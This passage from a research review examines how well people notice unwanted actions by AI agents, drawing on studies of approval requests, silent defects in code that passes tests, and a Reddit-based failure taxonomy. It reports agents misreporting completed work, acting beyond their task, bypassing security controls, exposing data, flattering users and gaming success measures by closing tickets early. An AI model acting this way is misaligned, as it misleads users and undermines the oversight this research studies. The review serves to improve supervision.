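Participants did not rate any one strategy best overall. The clearest differences were in trust, and they depended on the context. Chen and colleagues conclude that involving people as much as possible isn't enough, because supervision also has to bring the important decisions to their attention in time.

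### Why risky steps look routine

In the same study, whether people stepped in depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to need their judgement, not just on having the controls to do so.

An agent performs risky and harmless steps in the same way. A click that agrees to share personal data looks like a click that closes a cookie banner, and the agent may describe both in the same tone. The page often shows no sign of a problem, because the step succeeds and the task continues.

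People notice unwanted actions more often when the result visibly differs from what they wanted. In the deceptive-design study by Tang and colleagues, 70 percent of participants noticed and corrected a mismatch such as an extra item in the shopping basket. When a website put important information where people seldom look, only 20 percent of those working alone avoided the trap, compared with 33 percent of those supervising the agent. Participants almost always examined an action when the agent asked them to confirm it, for instance before placing an order. Such requests were rare in that study, so participants had little chance to get used to them.

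People can also fail to notice that an action goes too far when it looks helpful. In Yan's experiment, most of the people who decided on every action approved an unrequested confirmation call to the airport, but only 21 percent approved a public post that the user was travelling. About a third approved each of the other actions, which included reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet. Plain descriptions were equally available for every action, but a confirmation call sounds like good service, whereas announcing an absence from home is a familiar risk.

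Sometimes the risk of a command depends on facts that the request doesn't contain. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands. Some players disputed the game's answers. For example, reading a certain settings file exposes passwords for online services if the developer keeps them there, but is much less risky otherwise. A player who doesn't know whether the file contains passwords can't judge the command, however carefully they read it.

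### Silent defects in code that passes its tests

After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment that covered most of the chain. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python did six small programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied tests in two, and had a silent defect, one that the tests did not catch, in the other two.

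The agent edited the file without waiting for approval, so the experiment examines how people review changes that have already taken effect. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. They had been told that passing the supplied tests did not guarantee correct code.

The researchers distinguish three senses of oversight:

| Sense | What it means | How they measured it |
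|---|---|---|
| Perceived | How carefully and successfully people think they checked | Ratings of confidence and thoroughness, from 1 to 5 |
| Behavioural | What people visibly did to check | Reading code, rereading requirements, running examples, asking questions |
| Effective | Whether the checking worked | Whether they fixed the planted defect |

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. Most failures did not come from a lack of activity, as the researchers showed by tracing how far each attempt got:

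| Stage reached | Tasks | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The code contained a silent defect | 71 | |
| The participant checked beyond the supplied tests | 65 | 92% |
| They checked something relevant to the task's risks | 40 | 62% |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 88% |
| They recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| They fixed it | 26 | 87% |

The other two repairs happened outside this sequence. By far the largest loss occurred when people chose what to check. In 23 tasks, they chose generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent whether the code was right.

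In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could reveal the fault by testing a charge with an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Testing a cancelled charge was also sensible but wouldn't reveal it. To think of the refund test, a participant had to consider how the code might be wrong, whereas most generic checks only show whether it runs.

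Even good evidence wasn't always enough. In five tasks, participants produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

### Why confidence is a poor warning

In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Asking participants "Are you sure?" would therefore have caught few of these mistakes.

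Ratings of thoroughness were a little more useful, but mainly for comparing tasks done by the same person. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect.

Successful participants also spent longer on each task, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the code, so this doesn't show how much longer people need to notice a defect. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably predict whether somebody would catch the defect, so a product couldn't easily use them to detect a lapse.

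Beginners fixed 17 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to the share fixed. Usage data from Claude Code show that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, but the result on defects does not support the idea that they are also better at finding its mistakes.

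### The effect of a visible failure

Seeing an agent fail might make people more careful. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When the agent completed a task correctly in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The researchers suggest that a visible failure briefly renews people's attention and that a single success may be enough to end this effect.

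The evidence for this is thin. The 11 tasks came from only six people. The tasks also varied in difficulty, with repair rates from 8 to 75 percent, although the difference remained after adjusting for this. Participants fixed about 39 percent of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If a failure only raised attention for a while, the rate should have fallen back to about 39 percent, but it fell to 9 percent. Either the correct task made people unusually complacent, or the six people and their tasks were not typical.

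Seeing their own mistakes may have had a more lasting effect on participants. After they completed three tasks and saw how their solutions had done, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. They were no more likely to check beyond the supplied tests, but more of their checks led them to recognise the defect. Practice could explain part of the improvement, and so could suspicion, since one participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". The first round is probably the better guide to everyday work, where nobody plants faults or tells people which ones they missed.

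### Which failures users report

Researchers running an experiment know where they put the faults, so they can count the ones participants miss. Reports from everyday use cover a much wider range of failures, but they leave out any that nobody noticed.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities that discuss AI tools, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for cases where an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect, and left out general complaints and problems that the agent was simply unable to solve. A language model found 4,367 posts describing 6,623 such failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories and seven groups:

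| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor use of time and resources | 29.0% | Running on without making progress |
| Departing from instructions or plans | 26.8% | Doing something other than the approved plan |
| Misreporting | 17.3% | Claiming to have updated a file it had not |
| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | Changing things outside the task |
| Poor social conduct | 6.8% | Sounding more certain than it should |
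| Exposing information | 2.5% | Revealing customers' names and bookings |
| Gaming a measure of success | 1.9% | Closing support requests before customers confirm a solution |

Some of these failures are unwanted actions, while others are irritations or waste. For instance, asking permission too often counts as misjudged authority, as does failing to ask. Many failures in the two largest groups are easy to see, such as a run that never ends or a result that ignores an instruction.

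The shares don't measure how often each failure happens, because people post about what annoys or surprises them, and the posts lean towards programming. The classifier also missed about a third of the failures that human readers identified in a test, though nearly all the failures it reported were real.

People's memories are also an unreliable record of agent failures. The researchers asked 73 experienced users to recall a time when an agent had let them down, and only half described a specific failure. They then showed each person written scenarios for five of the 23 categories of failure. Of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery, 13 had experienced it, although nobody in the study had mentioned it unprompted. How often people recalled a type of failure was unrelated to how many recognised it from a scenario.

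### Why serious failures seem hardest to notice

The same 73 people rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 categories, failures rated more serious tended to be rated harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Participants rated bypassing security controls and exposing information the most serious. Other failures they rated both serious and hard to notice included taking consequential actions without asking, giving sub-agents too much power, and falsely claiming to have done work.

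Part of the explanation is probably where the failures occur. A user sees flattery by reading the agent's reply, but a disabled security control may appear only in a settings file or a command. Being hard to notice can also make a failure more serious, since a leak found after a month does more damage than one stopped the same day. Mittal and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which people judge a failure to be more severe when they can see less of the agent's behaviour.

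Unfamiliarity may also explain some of the pattern. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did people who had only imagined it. Only one of 14 people had experienced exposed information and five of 17 a bypassed security control, while 15 of 17 had experienced an agent giving in to the user against the evidence. People may therefore have rated the rare failures as more serious and harder to notice because most had only imagined them.

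People can also report only the failures they noticed. If an agent exposed a user's data without the user finding out, that user would answer that it had not happened, and might add that it sounded hard to spot. The survey therefore can't show how many failures went unnoticed. Its ratings record what people expect to notice, and the experiment with silent defects shows how far people's confidence can differ from their performance.

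To prevent a repeat, people who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one leaned towards rewriting their instructions or checking the agent's work by hand. The latter remedies are quick to try, but they depend on the agent following its instructions or on the same user attention that failed before, whereas software can enforce a restriction.

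### Detection figures by technique

The studies below come closest to measuring how often people catch an agent's faults or an AI assistant's errors. Each used a different task and kind of fault:

| Technique | Study | Task and sample | Kind of fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan preview | He and colleagues, *Plan-Then-Execute* | Everyday tasks, about half of 248 people | Wrong or missing steps in a plan | About 13% distrusted faulty plans, and as many distrusted correct ones |
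| Live view | Tang and colleagues | Web tasks, 22 people | Deceptive website designs | Avoided in 85% of supervised tasks and 72% of tasks done alone |
| Approval request | Anthropic | Coding sessions, 1,053 testers | One dangerous command | 13.6% refused |
| Approval request | Yan | Simulated day with an assistant, 34 people approving every action | Seven actions beyond the task | 60% blocked |
| Approval request | scalex.dev | Browser game, 40,000 plays | Threatening commands | About two thirds caught |
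| Tests and code review after direct edits | Dissanayake and colleagues | Small Python tasks, 36 people | Silent defects | 39% fixed |
| Suggested text edits | Laban and colleagues, *Beyond the Chat* | Travel email, 35 people | Subtle factual errors | 23.4% kept out, or 43.5% with warnings and searches |
| Step-by-step spreadsheet agent | Sabouri and colleagues | Financial tasks, 16 people | Unknown number of problems | 2.12 problems found per session, against 1.75 with an ordinary agent |
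| Review of a finished data analysis | Gu and colleagues | Data questions, 22 people | Errors in the AI's analysis | At most 72% noticed |
| Organised action log | Peng and Li | Reviews of finished tasks, 12 people | Risky actions that were easy to miss | 76% found, or 42% with a summary and simple log |
| Trace of a finished run | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Web questions, 12 people | Wrong answers | 54% caught with either display |

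The figures in this table measure different outcomes (refusing a command, distrusting a plan, avoiding a trap and repairing a program), so they can't be used to rank live views first and plan previews last. Tang's participants often avoided a deceptive design without noticing it, so 85 percent overstates how many detected it. Dissanayake's figure of 39 percent slightly understates detection, because participants had to repair a defect as well as notice it.

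The choice of faults can matter more than the choice of technique. In Dissanayake's study, the repair rate with the same interface was 8 percent on one task and 75 percent on another. In Yan's experiment, leaving out the airport call would raise the share of excessive actions blocked from 60 to 68 percent.

People also had different expectations. Players of an approval game know that some commands are dangerous, and Gu's participants had practised on an analysis with a deliberate error, but Anthropic's testers did not know what the study was measuring.

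Few of the studies report how much sound work people rejected, so most of the detection rates are hard to interpret. In Yan's study, which is an exception, the people who decided on every action approved 94 percent of those the task required, so their false-alarm rate was about 6 percent.

Small samples add further uncertainty. Catching 13 of 24 wrong answers gives a rate of 54 percent, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 35 to 72 percent, even assuming the judgements are independent.

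### What a fair comparison would hold constant

Researchers could record a set of agent runs, plant the same unwanted actions in them, and randomly assign people to different displays. Participants would need the same instructions, knowledge of the task and time available, and they shouldn't know that the study is about catching unwanted actions. These actions should be rare enough for people to settle into a routine. Researchers would then count catches, false alarms and minutes spent, and note whether each catch came early enough to prevent the damage. Recording what people saw and understood would also show whether they missed an action because they didn't see it, didn't understand it, or didn't respond to it.

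Such a study would have to be large. If people caught 40 percent of unwanted actions with one display and 55 percent with another, researchers would need about 170 judgements of unwanted actions with each display to have an 80 percent chance of finding that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The study would need about 340 people if each person saw only one unwanted action, to keep faults rare. This is feasible, since Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 testers, but most of the studies in the table had fewer than 40 participants.

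Recorded runs would also miss one of the main benefits of planning, which is that a user who corrects a plan may prevent the agent from ever attempting an unwanted action. Measuring prevention requires live runs, as in the study by Chen and colleagues, where each person's choices change what the agent does next. Researchers would then have to report how many unwanted actions occurred with each technique as well as how many of them users caught, because an interface with a lower detection rate could still result in less harm.
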